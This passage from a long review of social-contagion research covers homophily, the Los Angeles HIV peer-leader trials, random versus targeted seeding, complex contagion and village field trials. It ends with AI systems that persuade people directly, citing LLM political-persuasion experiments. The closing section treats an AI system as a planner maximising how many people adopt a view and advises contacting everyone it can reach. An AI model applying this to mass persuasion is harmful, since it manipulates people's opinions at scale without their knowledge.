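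Aral and colleagues tried to do this in 2009 with users of an instant-messaging service. They used 46 characteristics to match people who had a friend using a new app with similar people who didn't. *Evidence for complex contagion models of social contagion from observational data* reports their conclusion that homophily could explain at least half of the adoptions. The true share may be higher, since matching can't account for traits that nobody recorded. In *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks* (2020), Easley, Patacchini and colleagues also inferred people's tastes from their earlier choices, which lowered the estimate of influence further. AI agents may present the same problem, because those built on the same language model may start out with similar tendencies.

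Newer estimators make the assumptions clearer but still depend on them. Clark (2026), in *Sensitivity Bounds and Conservative Inference for Contagion under Latent Homophily*, calculates how much influence would remain if hidden similarity had a given strength. If people with an adopting friend are three times as likely to adopt, and similarity could account for a factor of two, influence accounts for at least a factor of 1.5. Clark applied the method to two votes on the 2008 bank bailout in the US House of Representatives. The evidence that members influenced each other held up if hidden similarity was mild, but not if it was moderate or strong. In *Estimating peer effects in noisy, low-rank networks via network smoothing* (2026), smoking seemed clearly contagious before the analysis adjusted for hidden similarity, but the results were much less consistent afterwards.

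Another approach is to find something that changes a friend's behaviour but doesn't directly affect the person. *Estimating Peer Influence in Multilayer Networks* (2026) uses the characteristics of a friend's classmates who aren't the person's own classmates. Aral and Nicolaides (2017), in *Exercise contagion in a global social network*, used the weather where the friend lives. Among about 1.1 million runners, they found that exercise spreads between friends, but in a direction a planner wouldn't expect: less active runners influenced more active ones, but not the reverse.

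### What random exposure can settle

An AI system that controls who sees a message can avoid the problem by choosing the viewers at random. If it shows a friend's recommendation to a random half of the eligible users, the two halves will have similar hidden traits on average. In the running-app example, both halves would install the app equally often, and the planner would correctly conclude there was no influence.

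To measure a message's influence, a planner needs a comparison group that doesn't see it. Faruk and colleagues count a success whenever someone acts after seeing a friend's post. This is reasonable for resharing, since people can't easily reshare a post they haven't seen. But some people who buy a product after seeing a recommendation would have bought it anyway. If 12% of those who see the recommendation buy the product and 9% of those who don't see it also buy, the recommendation added about three percentage points, not 12.

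A random test measures an average for one message and one group of people, so it can't give a precise p for each tie. It can still narrow the intervals that a planner like DOSIM needs for strong and weak ties. Reliably detecting a difference between 12% and 9% takes about 1,600 people in each half of the test, which is easy for a large platform but impossible for a shelter with 150 youths.

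## Did planned selection work with real people?

The main field evidence for planned selection comes from drop-in centres for homeless youth in Los Angeles, where one research team ran three small pilots in 2016 and a larger trial from 2016 to 2018. Groups in which software chose the peer leaders did better on some measures than groups in which staff trained the most popular youths. But there were few groups, and the pilots' gain in HIV testing did not reappear in the trial.

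### The 2016 pilots

*Influence Maximization in the Field* (Yadav, Wilder and colleagues, 2017) compared three ways of choosing leaders, each in a separate pilot with its own group of youths. HEALER, the POMDP planner, chose the leaders in one pilot, and DOSIM, the robust planner, chose them in another. In the third, staff picked the youths with the most ties, which is the usual method in peer-led health programmes. Each pilot had three training sessions, with about four leaders in each. A month after the last session, the researchers asked the other youths whether anyone in the study had talked to them about HIV prevention.

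| | HEALER | DOSIM | Most popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youths recruited | 62 | 56 | 55 |
| Trained as leaders | 18% | 18% | 20% |
| Answered the follow-up survey | 73% | 73% | 65% |
| Non-leaders who had heard about HIV prevention | About 70% | About 70% | About 27% |
| Of those who had heard and had no recent HIV test at the start, share who then took one | 37% | 25% | 0% |
| Ties that joined two leaders | 8% | 4% | 21% |

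A tie between two leaders is wasted, because both have already had the training. The popular youths were often friends with one another, and in an average session they left about half of the network's communities without a new leader. HEALER's leaders came from every community in every session. DOSIM's leaders covered the communities no better than the popular youths did, but they informed as many people as HEALER's leaders, so coverage in each session can't fully explain how many people were informed.

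Going from 27% to 70% is an increase of about 160%, the figure Yadav and colleagues gave in their 2018 summary. The fuller 2017 report gives 184%, which doesn't match its own percentages.

### Why the pilots can't settle the question

Each method was tested in only one network, so nobody can separate the effect of the method from the effect of the group. The reported densities imply that youths in HEALER's network averaged about 4.8 ties each, compared with 3.2 in DOSIM's and 3.3 in the popularity network, although Yadav and colleagues argue that the three networks had similar structures. A message should spread more easily in a group with more ties per person.

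The researchers also simulated all three methods on the popularity network. HEALER reached about 53% more non-leaders than the popular youths did, and DOSIM about 76% more. Gains of that size would raise the 27% reached in the field to about 41% and 48%. The simulations therefore support the ranking of the methods but explain less than half of the gap between 27% and 70%.

In DOSIM's pilot, the selected leaders reached 70% of the non-leaders, compared with about 40% in simulation. Yadav and colleagues suspect that outside factors caused the difference. If so, those factors added about 30 percentage points in a comparison where the whole gap between methods was 43.

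The spreading model may be part of the problem. In *Activating the "Breakfast Club"*, Hu, Wilder and colleagues (2018) tested a model in which influence can also spread directly to people with no recorded tie to the influencer. It fitted data from youth networks significantly better than existing models did.

The testing figures depend on very few people. If all the leaders in the popularity pilot answered the follow-up survey, about 25 non-leaders did too, and about seven of them had heard the message. In HEALER's pilot, 58% of the youths had taken an HIV test in the six months before the study. If the popularity group was similar, the 0% is based on three or four people. Even if each of them had a 37% chance of taking a test, the chance that none did would be roughly one in five.

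*Piloting the use of artificial intelligence to enhance HIV prevention interventions* (Rice, Yoshioka-Maxwell and colleagues, 2018) used a broader count and found a smaller difference between HEALER's pilot and the popularity pilot, which took place at the same drop-in centre six months later. After three months, HIV testing had risen by 18.8% in HEALER's group and 8.1% in the popularity group. The paper also reports that condom use rose in HEALER's group. But an earlier manuscript on the same 62 youths, *Pilot Testing an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm That Selects Homeless Youth Peer Leaders* (Rice, Petering and colleagues, 2016), reports that the share having unprotected sex hardly changed, at 64% at the start and 66% after three months.

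The 2016 manuscript also shows that fewer than half of the youths HEALER selected became leaders. HEALER selected 24 youths over three weeks. Staff contacted 16 of them, and 11 took part, although only one declined outright. The result therefore partly reflects who was easy to find.

### How CHANGE works

The pilots showed the researchers what a shelter would struggle to do by itself. Interviewing everyone about their friends could take a week or more, and Facebook contacts missed too many of the friendships at the centre. DOSIM needed hours on a powerful computing system. Many of the chosen youths never came to the training.

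Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues (2018), in *End-to-End Influence Maximization in the Field*, designed a system called CHANGE to deal with these problems. It has three parts:

1. **Sampling the network.** Staff interview about a fifth of the youths. They pick half of these at random and then interview one random friend of each. With 100 youths, that means ten random youths and ten friends. The random half covers different parts of the network, and the friends, as in nomination, usually have more ties to report. The map also includes everyone the 20 youths name.
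2. **Choosing leaders without knowing p.** CHANGE looks for leaders with a high worst-case ratio, as DOSIM does, but lets p take any value on a grid from 0 to 1. In tests, the 2018 version reached about 90% of the largest possible spread whatever p was, and it ran in minutes on a laptop.
3. **Replanning after no-shows.** CHANGE assumes that each invited youth has a 50% chance of attending. After each session, staff enter who came, and the system chooses the next group to complement the leaders already trained.

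ARISEN, the earlier sampling method from some of the same researchers, has better theoretical support, but it requires staff to find particular youths one after another and stops if one is missing. Wilder and colleagues first checked with 72 youths that the simpler sampling was practical and that the youths' reports of their friendships were accurate enough for choosing leaders.

CHANGE picks leaders greedily. For a known p, Wilder and colleagues prove that this achieves at least (e − 1)/(2e − 1), or about 39%, of the spread of the best adaptive policy. The proof relies on diminishing returns, which still hold because CHANGE learns only who attended, not which ties exist.

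For the later trial, the team replaced the method for handling unknown p with one that, like DOSIM, produces a mixed strategy. The new method guarantees (1 − 1/e)², or about 40%, of the best worst-case ratio that any mixed strategy could achieve.

In a pilot with 64 youths, staff interviewed only 18% of them about their friends, and the leaders reached 80% of the youths. HEALER and DOSIM, which used the whole network, did about as well. But the pilot again covered a single network and had no comparison group of its own.

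### The trial with 713 youths

The larger trial compared CHANGE with choosing the most popular youths as peer leaders and with an observation group that had none. It ran at three drop-in centres from September 2016 to October 2018. Each centre hosted each of the three arms once, which made nine networks, with six months between arms so that most of the clients would have moved on. The researchers didn't assign youths to arms at random, because leaders and non-leaders in the same centre talk to one another.

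*A Peer-Led, Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Social Network Intervention to Prevent HIV Among Youth* (Rice, Wilder and colleagues, 2021) reports that 20% of the youths in the CHANGE and popularity arms became leaders. *Clinical trial of an AI-augmented intervention for HIV prevention in youth* (Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues, 2020) puts the share at about 15%. Leaders had four hours of training, then seven weeks of short check-ins. The popularity arm had better data than CHANGE because it used a survey of the whole network, while CHANGE used interviews with about a fifth of it.

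The clearest difference was in the share of youths who reported condomless anal sex in the past month. The rates in the abstract of *Preliminary Results from a Peer-Led, Social Network Intervention, Augmented by Artificial Intelligence* (Rice, Onasch-Vera and colleagues, 2020) don't match those implied by the counts in its results table. The counts are more reliable because the 2021 article repeats them.

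| Arm and source | Start | One month | Three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHANGE, from the counts | 27.3% | 18.1% | 17.5% |
| CHANGE, 2020 abstract | 24.0% | 16.8% | 14.0% |
| Popularity, from the counts | 33.7% | 34.7% | 24.1% |
| Popularity, 2020 abstract | 38.5% | 36.9% | 29.5% |
| Observation, from the counts | 21.5% | 21.0% | 23.7% |
| Observation, 2020 abstract | 21.4% | 20.9% | 23.5% |

In both sets of figures, the rate after three months had fallen by nine or ten percentage points in the CHANGE and popularity arms and risen slightly in the observation arm. The fall came within a month in the CHANGE arm and later in the popularity arm. Rice and colleagues suggest that popular youths have overlapping circles of friends, so a message from them takes longer to reach everyone. Speed matters because many youths leave a centre within months.

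The other outcomes showed little or no difference between the arms:

- **HIV testing:** the share of youths with a test in the past six months went from 74% to 75% in the CHANGE arm, from 67% to 74% in the popularity arm and from 72% to 83% in the observation arm. After one month it was between 80% and 82% in all three.
- **Condomless vaginal sex:** the rate fell in every arm. The extra fall with CHANGE, compared with observation, was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.
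- **HIV knowledge:** scores rose more in the two arms with leaders than in the observation arm, but mainly because the leaders themselves had learned more.

The testing result weakens the most striking claim from the pilots. Leaders in both arms encouraged their friends to take an HIV test, yet the group with no leaders ended with the highest testing rate. Rice and colleagues suggest that asking youths about testing may be enough to prompt them to do it, at least where a test is easy to get. The same effect may explain some of the testing in HEALER's pilot.

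The published outcomes also don't include the number of youths who heard the message, which CHANGE is designed to maximise. The trial tests whether better selection changed behaviour, but not whether the message spread as the model predicted.

### Is the difference between CHANGE and popularity real?

Wilder and colleagues conclude that CHANGE was substantially more effective than choosing popular youths. In their main analysis, they compared each arm with the observation arm, adjusting for differences between the youths. An odds ratio below 1 means that a behaviour fell more than it did in the observation arm. For condomless anal sex, the odds ratio was 0.69 for CHANGE (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.98) and 0.80 for the popularity arm (0.55 to 1.17).

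The intervals for CHANGE and popularity overlap almost completely, so these results don't show that CHANGE worked better, even though only its interval excludes 1. In the raw counts, the odds at three months had fallen by about 50% with CHANGE and about 45% with popularity, relative to the observation arm. Rice and colleagues found a larger fall with CHANGE than with popularity in the first month (odds ratio 0.43, interval 0.19 to 0.97), but they chose this comparison after the main analysis. The main result for CHANGE is also less statistically significant than their abstract suggests, with P < 0.001 in the abstract but P = 0.03 in the results section.

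Even P = 0.03 may be too favourable. Youths in the same network influence one another and share staff and events, so 713 youths in nine networks provide less information than 713 unconnected people. The analysis adjusts for the centre and for repeated answers from the same person, but neither paper describes a correction for networks. By a rough estimate, a correlation of just 0.01 between the changes in behaviour of youths in the same network would widen CHANGE's interval enough to include 1.

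The arms also differed from the start. In the popularity arm, 35% of the youths identified as lesbian, gay, bisexual, queer or asexual, compared with 47% in the CHANGE arm, and fewer were sleeping on the street. Both arms with leaders began with higher rates of condomless anal sex than the observation arm, so their rates had more room to fall. At three months, the popularity arm's rate had fallen only to the observation arm's level, while CHANGE's rate was about six points lower than both. Statistical adjustment can account for differences the researchers measured, but not for others, such as changes at a centre between one arm and the next.

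Many youths dropped out. Follow-up was 66.5% at one month and 58.5% at three months, and it was lowest in the popularity arm, where about half had dropped out by the end. Those who missed both surveys knew less about HIV and used the centres less. Wilder and colleagues found no link between risky sex at the start of the study and dropping out later, which is reassuring, but we can't tell from it whether the missing youths changed their behaviour afterwards.

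The survey question about condom use also changed. The researchers asked most youths about the last time they had sex with each recent partner. But they asked the first 54 youths in the popularity arm, about a quarter of it, how often they had used a condom in the past month, and counted anything below "almost always" as risky. Someone who used a condom the last time but only sometimes during the month would count as risky only under the question about the past month. This may have raised the popularity arm's starting rate. Rice and colleagues explain the change in the 2020 preprint, but the 2021 article describes only the question about partners.

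Those 54 youths may be the group from the popularity pilot, which had 55. They came from the centre where HEALER's pilot took place, at about the time of the popularity pilot. CHANGE's pilot had 64 youths, as did the smallest network in the trial's CHANGE arm. If these are the same groups, the trial partly continues the pilots and is not an independent check on them.

The trial gives moderate evidence that peer leaders chosen by CHANGE reduced one risky behaviour, and weaker evidence that they did so sooner than popular leaders did. It doesn't show a lasting advantage over choosing leaders by popularity. It also doesn't show which part of CHANGE helped, because the complete system chose every leader in that arm.

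### How much of this supports the POMDP?

The 713-person trial is evidence for choosing leaders jointly and replanning, but not for the POMDP method, which CHANGE does not use. Wilder and colleagues rejected that method because the problem was too large, and CHANGE never chooses someone for the information that person might provide.

CAIMS, another POMDP planner, had a feasibility trial with 54 youths, where most invitations failed. Yadav and colleagues compared it with greedy selection only in simulation, where CAIMS reached 31% more people. The field evidence that a POMDP planner spreads a message better than a simpler method therefore comes only from HEALER's single network, with 11 leaders. DOSIM, which doesn't plan for later rounds, did about as well in its own pilot.

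HEALER's pilot was also a weak test of planning with uncertain ties. The researchers gave every pair of youths with no recorded friendship a 0.01 probability of being friends, which implies an expected total of fewer than 20 missing friendships in the whole network of 62 people. The leaders then gave information about an average of 16 uncertain friendships per session. If most of those friendships were real, the initial estimate was far too low.

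### What has happened since the trial

No independent team appears to have published a replication of the trial. A replication would be especially useful because the people who built CHANGE also ran the trial. In 2021, Rice and colleagues planned to put the algorithm online for any community agency to use for free, but they expected that agencies would need further research on how to use it. There is no clear evidence that shelters have used it regularly since then.

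The closest related project is the University of Denver's *GUIDE*, which aims to use an AI algorithm in a peer programme on substance use among homeless youth. It addresses a different problem, how to form groups that include lower-risk peers, because high-risk youths who meet only one another may encourage each other's drug use. Even a good result from GUIDE would be weak evidence on whether CHANGE picks better messengers than a popularity count does.

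## Would contacting a few more people at random do as well?

None of the Los Angeles trials had a group in which staff picked the peer leaders at random. The trials compared one deliberate way of choosing with another, so they can't show whether choosing carefully was worth the effort. A planner could instead skip mapping the network and spend the money on contacting more people.

Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2025), in *Just a Few Seeds More*, argue that contacting a few more people at random is often the better use of the money. They studied the independent cascade on a broad range of random networks and found that either picking slightly more seeds at random reaches more people than the best possible choice of the original number, or even the best choice doesn't reach many people.

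### Why a few random seeds can be enough

The argument starts, as Kempe and colleagues' proof does, by tossing the coin for every tie in advance and keeping only the ties that succeed. If ties are mutual, the surviving ties divide the network into separate groups, and a seed reaches everyone in its own group and nobody else. In a large random network, either all the groups are tiny, or one of them, called the giant component, contains a sizeable share of the network and the rest are tiny.

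Suppose the giant component contains 300 of 1,000 people. A planner who knew the result of every toss would seed one of the 300, and any further seed could add only a tiny group. The chance that ten people picked at random all fall outside the giant component is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so they reach at least 290 people on average. Real planners can't foresee the tosses, so even with a perfect map of the network, their best single seed might miss the giant component.

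In a random network where people have d ties on average, the giant component's share of the network, α, solves

α = 1 − e^(−pdα).

The product pd is the number of friends to whom an average person would pass the message. The table shows how many random seeds are needed for a 95% chance that at least one is in the giant component of a very large network.

| pd | Share of people in the giant component | Random seeds needed |
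|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 9% | 31 |
| 1.1 | 18% | 16 |
| 1.2 | 31% | 8 |
| 1.5 | 58% | 4 |
| 2 | 80% | 2 |

If pd is 1 or less, there is no giant component.

In the working-paper version, Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2018) state this as a theorem, comparing random seeds with s seeds chosen by an "omniscient" planner who knows every toss. If pd is above 1, s + x random seeds do at least as well in the limit of a very large network, provided x grows with the network, however slowly. A fixed number of extra seeds is enough to come within 5% of the omniscient planner, however large the network. If pd is 1 or less, the share of the network that even the omniscient planner reaches shrinks towards zero as the network grows. Both results assume s is small compared with the size of the network.

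Random seeding also needs few extra seeds in networks of ordinary size. In simulations with 1,000 people and pd = 1.5, seven random seeds came within 5% of the reach of five omniscient ones. Similarly, 23 random seeds came within 5% of the reach of 20 omniscient ones when pd = 2.

This result holds even when the network has hubs. A random draw will rarely include a hub, but it is likely to include some of the hub's many friends, who can pass the message to it. In a star where everyone has a mutual tie to the centre and p is 0.5, seeding the centre reaches about half of the people. One random seed reaches about a quarter on average, because it has a 50% chance of passing the message to the centre. Five random seeds reach about 97% as many people as the centre would.

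Akbarpour and colleagues prove that if large hubs are common enough, the result holds for any fixed p above zero. For networks with fewer large hubs, the working paper gives the condition pd > (b − 1)(b − 2), where d is now the smallest expected number of ties and b measures how quickly large hubs become rare. This looks like a mistake, because the proof uses the variance of the number of ties where it should use the average of that number's square. The corrected condition is pd > (b − 2)/(b − 1), which is easier to meet and correctly approaches pd > 1 as hubs disappear.

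One-way ties are more of a problem for random seeding. In the earlier star, where everyone listens to the centre but the centre listens to nobody, ten random seeds among 100 people reach only 19 on average, because they have a 10% chance of including the centre. Akbarpour and colleagues extend their theorem to one-way ties, but only in random networks without such hubs. A social media account that has millions of followers and follows few back is more like the centre of the star.

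### How many extra seeds real networks need

The working paper also reports simulations on village networks from two earlier studies, one of news about a microfinance programme in India and the other of weather insurance among rice farmers in China. The simulations use each study's own model of how news spreads. The table shows how many random seeds were needed to come within 5% of seeds chosen for their central position in the network.

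| Network | Central seeds | People reached | Random seeds | People reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian villages | 5 | 165 | 8 | 159 |
| Indian villages | 10 | 175 | 11 | 169 |
| Chinese villages | 2 | 12 | 4 | 13 |
| Chinese villages | 5 | 20 | 6 | 19 |

In the Indian villages, going from five central seeds to ten added only ten people, so choosing seeds better could add little. On a Facebook network of nearly 4,000 people with p = 5%, ten random seeds reached more people than 11 central ones. The central people's audiences overlap, as did those of the hubs among Kempe and colleagues' physicists.

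The central seeds in these comparisons come from ranking people one by one. Greedy selection avoids much of the overlap in whom the seeds reach, so it would be harder for random seeding to match. Adding three seeds to five is also a 60% increase. That takes little extra work if each seed only needs a text message, but a lot if each is a peer leader who needs four hours of training and weeks of check-ins.

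### When the choice of seeds still matters

Akbarpour and colleagues conclude that a planner who doubts random seeding should first reconsider whether word of mouth will work at all. This is good advice if success means reaching a large share of the network, but a small share of a large network can still be many people.

Suppose a city of 100,000 has 20 local organisers, each with ties to 500 people. There are no other ties, and p is 10%. Seeding the organisers reaches about 1,020 people, while 20 random seeds reach about 30. Under the theorem, this is a case where even the best choice spreads little, since 1,020 people are 1% of the city. But careful selection reaches 34 times as many people as random selection, which could matter a great deal if the message is about HIV.

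*Phase Transition in the Maximal Influence Problem* (2017), a separate study based on percolation theory, finds less benefit from careful selection when influence is weak. In random networks without hubs, each extra seed then reaches one more small cluster, however it is chosen. Selection matters most near the threshold, where a giant component is just starting to form. Eckles and colleagues add that the random-seeding result is an average over random networks and covers only cascades that reach a sizeable share of the network. It gives no guarantee for a planner's particular network.

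It can be hard to tell which side of the threshold a real group is on. The interview networks in the HEAL simulations had about five ties per person. With p = 0.1 and one attempt per friend, pd is about 0.5, well below the threshold. But the youths in that model keep trying, so each friend has a 79% chance of hearing within 15 steps, which raises pd to about 4, above the threshold.

A deadline also makes selection more valuable, because a random seed may need several steps to reach a hub. In the Indian villages, random seeding needed between 3 and 13 extra seeds to match central seeds when the message had only one or two steps to spread. With four steps, it needed fewer than seven. In theory, random seeding may need a multiple of the number of chosen seeds, not just a few more.

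Random choice works less well for stopping a spread than for starting one. If one random person in the mutual star catches a disease, vaccinating the centre stops it completely, while vaccinating a few random people hardly helps. Akbarpour and colleagues conjecture that choosing at random may require vaccinating extra people amounting to a fixed share of the whole network. A defender trying to contain a harmful message faces the same problem.

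The case for central seeds is weaker if people can also hear the news outside the network. Fisher and a co-author (2021) show that a highly central seed beats a random one if people can learn only through the network, but they consider that condition implausible.

### When one friend is not enough

The random-seeding result assumes that a single friend can pass on the message. People may accept news from one friend but want to see several friends adopt a new farming method before trying it themselves. Sociologists call the second case complex contagion, a term from a 2007 paper by Centola and Macy. Akbarpour and colleagues acknowledge that random seeding does poorly under complex contagion, even with a few extra seeds.

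Suppose 100 people stand in a ring, and each has ties to the two nearest people on each side. Each person adopts a new habit once two of their four neighbours have. If the planner seeds persons 1 and 2, person 3 has ties to both and adopts. Person 4 has ties to 2 and 3 and adopts next, and the habit spreads round the whole ring. But if the two seeds are more than four places apart, nobody has ties to both, so the habit doesn't spread. If the planner picks the second seed at random, the chance that it is close enough to the first is only 8 in 99.

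Extra random seeds help, because two of them may land close together by chance. On a ring of 100, ten random seeds almost always succeed. For a 95% chance of success, a ring of 10,000 needs about 87 and a ring of a million needs about 870, while two neighbouring seeds are enough on a ring of any size. The number of random seeds needed grows with the square root of the network's size, so a large network needs far more than a few extra.

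Diminishing returns also fail on the ring. With no other seeds, seeding person 2 adds one person. With person 1 already a seed, it adds 99. The 63% guarantee for greedy selection depends on diminishing returns, so it no longer applies. (The linear threshold model keeps diminishing returns because it draws each person's threshold at random, so one friend is sometimes enough.)

Greedy selection works on this ring because it would choose the seed that gives the gain of 99. It would probably fail if everyone had three neighbours on each side and needed three of them to adopt first. No second seed would then add more than itself, so greedy selection would not favour one near the first. If it broke the tie at random, the second seed would have only a 12% chance of being close enough to the first for a third to start a cascade.

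Several of the planners described earlier are designed to keep their seeds apart. HEAL takes one from each part of the network, and ARISEN is meant to place one in each large community. If people adopt only after two of their friends have, such a plan could leave every community with a single seed and no spread.

But the ring is an extreme case, because nobody on it ever adopts after seeing only one friend do so. Suppose instead that each person has a 5% chance of adopting after a single exposure. Ten seeds placed far apart have 40 neighbours between them, and if any of those neighbours adopts, the habit spreads around the whole ring. The probability of this is 87%, and it is still 55% if the chance of adopting after a single exposure is only 2%.

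Sassine and Rahmandad (2024) find that if people have even a low chance of adopting after one contact, complex contagion spreads better in random networks than in clustered ones, where friends share friends. Researchers had previously thought the opposite. Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, describe the choice as one between reach and reinforcement. A planner faces the same choice when placing seeds, because seeds far apart reach more groups but reinforce one another less.

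### What trials in villages found

Several research teams have randomly assigned whole villages to different methods of choosing seeds. This avoids one problem of the Los Angeles studies, which did not assign methods at random and tried each one on at most three networks.

In *Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change*, Kim, Hwong and colleagues (2015) studied 5,773 people in 32 villages in Honduras. They gave 5% of the people in a village either multivitamins or chlorine for purifying water, along with four tickets to pass on. Anyone who redeemed one at a local shop got the product and four more tickets. For each product, the seeds were random people in nine villages, the people with the most ties in another nine, and friends named by random people in a further nine.

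*Using Gossips to Spread Information* (Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2019) reports two trials in India. In 213 villages in Karnataka, researchers told three or five households about a free prize draw that anyone could enter by phone. The households were either chosen at random, those of village elders, or those of "gossips", people whom other villagers had named as good at spreading news. In 521 villages in Haryana, six people per village received regular reminders for a year to tell others about vaccination camps. The table shows the results.

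| Outcome | Random seeds | Seeds named by others | Third method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin tickets redeemed (Kim and colleagues) | 66.2% | 74.3% (friends) | 61.0% (most ties) |
| Calls per village (Banerjee and colleagues) | 8.1 | 11.7 (gossips) | 6.9 (elders) |
| Children vaccinated per monthly camp (Banerjee and colleagues) | 18.1 | 23 (gossips) | In between (people whom villagers trust) |

Seeds named by others did best in all three comparisons. The people with the most ties did worse than randomly chosen people at spreading vitamins and no better at spreading chlorine, even though they had 2.2 times as many ties. Choosing named friends clearly helped only with the vitamins. With nine villages per method, a few unusual villages could affect the result.

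Hsiao and Christakis (2026), in *The Influence “Paradox”*, reanalysed the Honduran data to find out why hubs did badly. Where researchers had seeded the best-connected people, villages whose ties were concentrated on a few individuals took up less chlorine. Vitamin uptake showed little such relationship, and what there was came mostly from one village. They suggest that chlorine requires more reinforcement, and that people in hub-centred networks have too few ties to one another to provide it. But they infer the need for reinforcement from chlorine's lower uptake, which might also mean that fewer people wanted it.

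In the prize-draw trial, gossips brought in 44% more calls than random households, while five seeds did not do significantly better than three. That seems to favour choosing better seeds over adding more. But villages had about 197 households on average, and even gossips brought in calls equal to only about 6% of that number. This fits the second half of Akbarpour and colleagues' claim, that where random seeding falls short, even good seeds may not spread the message far.

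Banerjee and colleagues reply that random seeding matches careful selection only if the message has unlimited time to spread, one contact is enough, and the number of seeds grows without limit. They consider none of these conditions plausible in their villages. The time limit is a stronger objection than the number of seeds, because a handful of seeds is enough when influence is well above the threshold.

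The gossips' success may also have little to do with the network. Banerjee and colleagues later mapped the villages where the seeds had been chosen at random, and found that news spread further if the seeds happened to include a gossip. Accounting for the seeds' positions in the network hardly reduced this effect, although it made the estimate less precise. The villagers may have named people who are talkative or persuasive, which a map of friendships wouldn't show.

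The best field evidence for complex contagion comes from 200 villages in Malawi. In *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2021) tested whether training central farmers would spread a new farming technology. They chose whom to train by simulating simple and complex contagion on each village's network (described in the 2018 working-paper version). Choosing central farmers helped start the spread, and the results were consistent with many farmers needing to learn from more than one person.

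Akbarpour and colleagues interpret the same trial differently. They note that the technology spread very little beyond the trained farmers under any method, as their theory predicts when influence is weak. Low adoption alone is not enough to determine whether people in a village need two teachers or whether a single teacher rarely persuades anyone.

Another trial in Honduras comes closest to measuring how many extra random seeds it takes to match a better method. In *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, Airoldi and Christakis (2024) followed 24,702 people in 176 villages. Health workers visited selected households every month for 22 months to teach them about the health of mothers and babies. The researchers varied the share of households visited, from none to all, and whether they picked households at random or through friend nomination. They then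 measured 117 kinds of knowledge, attitudes and practices across each village.

For 34 of the 117 outcomes, nomination was clearly more efficient, achieving the same result with fewer households. The average difference was 7.4 percentage points, or about four households in a typical village of about 57. For example, nomination required 32% of households instead of 39% for the belief that fathers should go along to prenatal appointments. When the researchers counted only the households that received most of the visits, nomination did better on 93 outcomes, but the average difference was 2.9 points, or fewer than two households.

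These averages cover only the outcomes where nomination did better, so they overstate its typical advantage. In 84 of the 117 cases, the visits had no clear effect even on the households that received them, which left little to spread. Still, the saving is close to what we would expect if the random-seeding argument is right that a few more random households do about as well as a better method. The best possible seeds might have saved more, but the trial didn't test them.

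### Whether to pay for a map or for more contacts

A planner should compare the cost of mapping the network with the cost of the extra contacts that would replace the map. Akbarpour and colleagues cite an estimate that surveying the networks of 120 Indian villages would take more than eight months and cost about $190,000, or roughly $1,600 per village. If contacting three more people at random in each village would work as well, the map is worth buying only when each contact costs more than about $530. An AI system that sends messages can contact another person for almost nothing, so it may have little reason to map the network until people start to ignore it. Asking a few villagers to name a gossip is a cheap option between mapping the whole network and choosing people at random.

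This comparison makes sense only if hearing from one friend is enough to persuade someone, so the planner should check that first. One way is to randomly vary how many of a person's friends pass on the message. Lee, Lazer and Riedl (2025) did this in a country-scale marketing experiment that encouraged either one or two of a person's friends to share a coupon for mobile data. If one friend's message persuades 10% of people and friends act independently, two should persuade 19%. A figure well above 19% would be evidence that people need reinforcement and that the planner should place seeds near one another.

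A planner who can't run such a test could seed pairs of friends in different parts of the network. In the example with a giant component of 30%, using ten seeds as five pairs raises the chance of missing the component from 3% to at most 17%. That is a modest loss if one friend's influence turns out to be enough, whereas scattered seeds might reach nobody else if people need two.

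## What changes when an AI system talks to people itself?

In the Los Angeles trials, software chose the peer leaders, but people held all the conversations. When an AI system talks to people itself, several assumptions behind the choice of seeds no longer apply.

| Assumption | A shelter that trains peer leaders | An AI system that holds conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The planner can contact only a few people | True: staff can train three or four youths per session | Mostly false: another message costs almost nothing, although people's attention is limited |
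| Contacting a seed always influences them | Close to true for youths who finish the training | False: many people ignore the message, and many others read it without changing their minds |
| Influence lasts | Uncertain: the main trial followed youths for three months | Mostly false: most of the effect fades within months |
| Influence travels only along ties | Roughly true, although advice also seems to reach people with no recorded tie | False: the system can write to anyone whose address it has |
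| The planner sees only ties | True of HEALER | False: the system reads every reply, but not what people tell their friends |

### When contacting everyone beats choosing

Suppose an AI system persuades 10% of the people it contacts in a town of 1,000, and each person it persuades brings in two others. If it can contact only ten people, it persuades one on average, who brings in two more, for a total of three. If it contacts all 1,000, it persuades 100 on average, even if none of them tells anyone else.

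Word of mouth is still more efficient per message. The small campaign influences one person for every 3.3 messages, while the large one needs ten. Contacting everyone is the better choice only because messages are cheap. Better seeds wouldn't close the gap. Even if the planner found ten people who would each bring in 20 others once persuaded, the small campaign would reach only 21 people on average, because a message persuades about one in ten of the people who receive it.

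In the classic model, an extra seed never lowers the spread, so a planner with free contacts should simply contact everyone. Real people can react badly to a message, so the planner has to decide about each person separately. The value of contacting person i is roughly

τᵢ × (1 + rᵢ) − cᵢ,

where τᵢ is how much the contact raises the chance that i adopts the view, rᵢ is the number of others whom i would bring in and who would not otherwise have adopted it, and cᵢ is the cost of the contact, measured in people influenced. With few contacts available, the planner picks the people with the highest values, and rᵢ can decide who they are. When cᵢ is close to zero, the planner should contact everyone whose τᵢ is positive. The network then affects how large the benefit is, but not whether there is one. As the system contacts more people, rᵢ also shrinks, because i's friends are more likely to have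 heard from the system directly.

### How much one conversation changes

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each person talked for about nine minutes on average with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on a political issue. Compared with a control group, the average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. For two of the models, conversations moved people 41% and 52% more than a 200-word message from the same model.

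Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an election in the United States, Canada or Poland. Afterwards, the two groups' preferences differed by 2.9 points in the United States, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. The chatbots argued for opposing candidates, so if they were equally persuasive, each moved people by about half these amounts.

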